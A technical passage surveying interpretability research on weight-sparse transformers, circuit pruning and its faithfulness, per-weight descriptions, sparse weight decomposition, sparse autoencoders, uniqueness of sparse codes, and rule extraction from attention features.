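Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then found them in the complete model. The errors on long lists closely tracked the strength of the averaged signal. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a similar method. These successful predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size alone, because nobody had used the predicted behaviour to find the explanation. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a small transformer also uses averages, but it compares them with the share of a start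 marker, so the effect of length cancels out.

The bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The circuit's six main components have 283 connections to the rest of the model, so it would have been difficult to find without the task. The researchers chose all three circuits because they looked simple, but each still took a researcher about a day.

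### What sparse weights cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Better software could reduce part of this, but today's chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered at random. Gao and colleagues expect that weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and that nobody will train a leading model this way.

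At a fixed size, making a model's weights sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gives smaller circuits and better predictions. So far, though, researchers haven't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, Leo Gao defends weight sparsity as a straightforward way to guarantee few interactions between a model's parts, but calls the training cost "terrible".

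Since people will keep using dense models, Gao and colleagues also tried to connect sparse models to dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" at each layer that translates either model's activations into the other's. The training rewarded combinations of the two models that start in one, cross a bridge, finish in the other and still give the dense model's predictions.

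Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one number in the sparse model and translating that change to the dense model. Changing a number that represents the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change to a number that represents whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they cover two examples in a four-layer model.

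### Circuits that pruning can invent

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two pronoun tasks. On a third task, predicting question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, which was to predict "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes. A model with thousands of nodes has so many possible subsets that the search can find one whose remaining signals happen to add up to the required answer.

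The circuits for real tasks were also flawed, because some nodes played a different role in them than in the complete model. In one circuit for pronouns, an attention head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because it kept only signals that are strong on names.

In another test, Drori pruned a model on sentences with one man and one woman, where the pronoun should refer to the first person named. A circuit can get these right by finding the first person's gender, or by finding the second person's and choosing the opposite. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The complete model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it must mostly have used the first method. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found circuits that were wrong on nearly all of the same-gender sentences.

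Drori's circuits are not directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, because Drori set unused nodes to zero instead of to their averages. This made the circuits smaller. Drori admits that using averages might have made them more faithful, but with around 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun, and attributes the faithfulness problems to the pruning method rather than sparse training. The successful predictions about long lists are therefore still good evidence for the bracket circuit, but the 16-fold difference in size is weaker evidence about how the models work than it first seems. A reply to Drori's post suggests testing circuits by switching off random or deliberately chosen subsets of the unused nodes, which would make it harder for errors to cancel out.

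### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task or a circuit. They asked when each individual weight matters:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these places to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions that try to describe them.
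3. Keep the weight only where a function returns "true", and measure how much of the lost performance comes back. Then keep it only where the function returns "false".
4. Accept the function if the first test recovers at least 75% of the loss, the second recovers at most 25%, and the function returns "true" at no more than half of all positions.

One weight in a model from Gao and colleagues was described by the function "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". Keeping the weight only at those words restored all the performance lost by removing it, while keeping it only at other words restored none.

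Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested each function on ten new pieces of text and counted a weight as interpretable only if the score was reliably high:

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the function | Reliably passed on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

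The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The advantage of sparse models is much clearer on new text, where almost all the apparent successes in dense models disappear. Even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description of this kind.

The functions describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most check a single word or its neighbours, and none keeps track of something across the text, such as whether a string is still open. This may be a limitation of the functions, since the short tests can't easily express such conditions. But the circuit for quotation marks connects distant positions, so seeing what it computes may require looking at several weights together.

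### Adding sparse weights after training

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse connections in models that other people had trained. They replace a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, that are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They choose A and B to reproduce the outputs of W on a sample of real activations, with a fixed total number of nonzero entries.

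Replacing one table in GPT-2 Small took a few thousand words or word fragments, whereas methods that train a replacement network needed about a million for similar accuracy. On four tasks, the resulting circuits also needed fewer connections. The new units created by splitting a table don't explain this by themselves, because the circuits needed more connections when Yan and colleagues split the same table exactly into two dense ones.

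Replacing all 48 tables in GPT-2 Small's layers at once was harder, because small errors build up from layer to layer. The loss was 3.90 at first and fell to 3.44 after Yan and colleagues retrained the nonzero entries. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 after training on 2.9 billion word fragments, about 140 times as many as Yan and colleagues used, not counting the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. About 32% of the weights were nonzero in both models, far more than the one in 1,000 that Gao and colleagues reached.

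Yan and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one of its tables. As for readability, they inspected six important units from a circuit that compares numbers and judged that four related to numbers, quantities or measurements. The units are easy to switch off individually, but Yan and colleagues warn that many interact and that not every unit has a single meaning.

### Sparse codes for activations

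Sparse autoencoders re-express a model's activations without changing its weights. They approximate each activation vector x as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are fixed directions called features and only a few of the f's are above zero for each input. People interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) describes features of a one-layer transformer that link up like an automaton. One feature is active on text in capitals and makes an underscore more likely. Another is active on underscores and makes capitals more likely. Together they can produce names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. Larger groups of features help to produce valid HTML. The symbol that one feature promotes has to appear in the text before it can activate the next feature. A diagram of these links looks like a weighted automaton, but other features also affect every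 prediction, and the diagram doesn't specify the probability the model gives to a whole string.

It is also unclear how far such features reflect the model itself. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that large autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. In the same year, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that the features scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as those from trained models. The words in a text already form recognisable patterns, and random layers can preserve these, so features, like the clusters in recurrent networks, need to be compared with those from an untrained network.

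A sparse description may not require autoencoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that a language model's feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and uses the neurons to trace circuits directly.

### When a sparse code is unique

Mathematics partly explains the disagreement between autoencoders. For example, suppose three features in a plane have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The vector (3, 1) is three times the first plus the second, but also twice the first plus the third. Both combinations use two features, so sparsity alone gives no reason to prefer either. This ambiguity doesn't arise when a vector needs only one feature.

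If every set of 2k features is linearly independent, a vector has at most one code with k or fewer active features. If it had two different ones, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k features, with coefficients that are not all zero, that adds up to zero. Linear independence rules this out.

Checking every set of 2k features is impractical, but a simpler test uses only μ, the largest overlap between any two feature directions, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. If a code has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features, every other code for the same vector has more. GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 dimensions, and with 32 times as many features, some pair must overlap by at least 0.0355. The test can therefore guarantee uniqueness only for codes with at most 14 active features, and the limit is lower in a real autoencoder whose features overlap more.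 Codes above the limit may still be unique.

These results assume that the features are already known. Learning them uniquely, up to their order and scale, also requires enough examples of different combinations of active features. Real autoencoders only approximate each vector and may not find the sparsest code, so the theorems don't apply to them directly. Even a unique code would only describe the vectors, and wouldn't show that the next layer computes with those features.

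### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, replaced the reading of examples with explicit rules. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 Small and used existing autoencoders for the inputs. From the model's weights, they then calculated how strongly each pair of input features attracts attention and how much each feature contributes to an output feature. This gives three kinds of rule:

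- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one pattern appears earlier and another appears now. For example, one feature is active at "then" if "If" came before it.
- An absence rule suppresses a feature when a certain pattern is present. A feature for the "com" at the end of web addresses weakens if "twitter" appears earlier, because "twitter" draws attention away from the "://".
- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. One feature tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times.

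For each output feature, the method keeps and ranks up to 10,000 pairs of input features, then predicts that the output feature is active if any of the top pairs matches. Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. The rules worked less well in later layers. To test the absence rules, they inserted distracting words into the text. Features in the first layer weakened as they added more copies of these words.

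Absence rules are hard to spot by reading passages that activate a feature, so extracting them is an advantage over reading examples. But the evaluation compared only the 100 passages that activated each feature most with 100 that didn't activate it at all. It left out passages with weak activation, which are probably harder to classify. The rules also describe only the attention layers, and in later layers they refer to input features that need their own descriptions.

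A list of skip-gram rules can be much shorter than the equivalent automaton. An automaton for one rule, such as "active at 'then' if 'If' came earlier", needs only three states: "If" hasn't appeared, it has appeared but the current word isn't "then", or it has appeared and the current word is "then". If 100 rules have 100 different first words and 100 different second words, the automaton needs a separate state for each combination of first words that could have appeared, which makes at least 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰.

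### What is missing from a list of features

A grammar determines every string of a language, whereas a circuit or a list of features usually explains one choice. The circuit for quotation marks determines which of two marks closes a string, but not when the string should end or what it may contain. Its behaviour could be written as the rules `string → 'text'` and `string → "text"`, but the symbol `text` would need rules that nobody has extracted. Circuits for all 20 Python tasks would still leave most of Python undescribed.

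The parts of a grammar are also discrete, while a feature's strength can matter. Gao and colleagues tried to replace every number in their circuits with one of two values, which often but not always worked. The average in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, in a simple list and in a nested list, and these levels shift as the text gets longer. A rule that ignores the shift would describe what the programmer wanted more accurately than what the model does.

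Rules for separate parts of a network also have to work together, and a small error in one layer can change which rule applies in the next. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (2026) fits logical rules to one block of a pretrained attention network at a time, then replaces the network with the combined circuit. The circuit gives a definite answer for every input it accepts, so researchers can compare it with the original network on any text, including text not used to find the rules.
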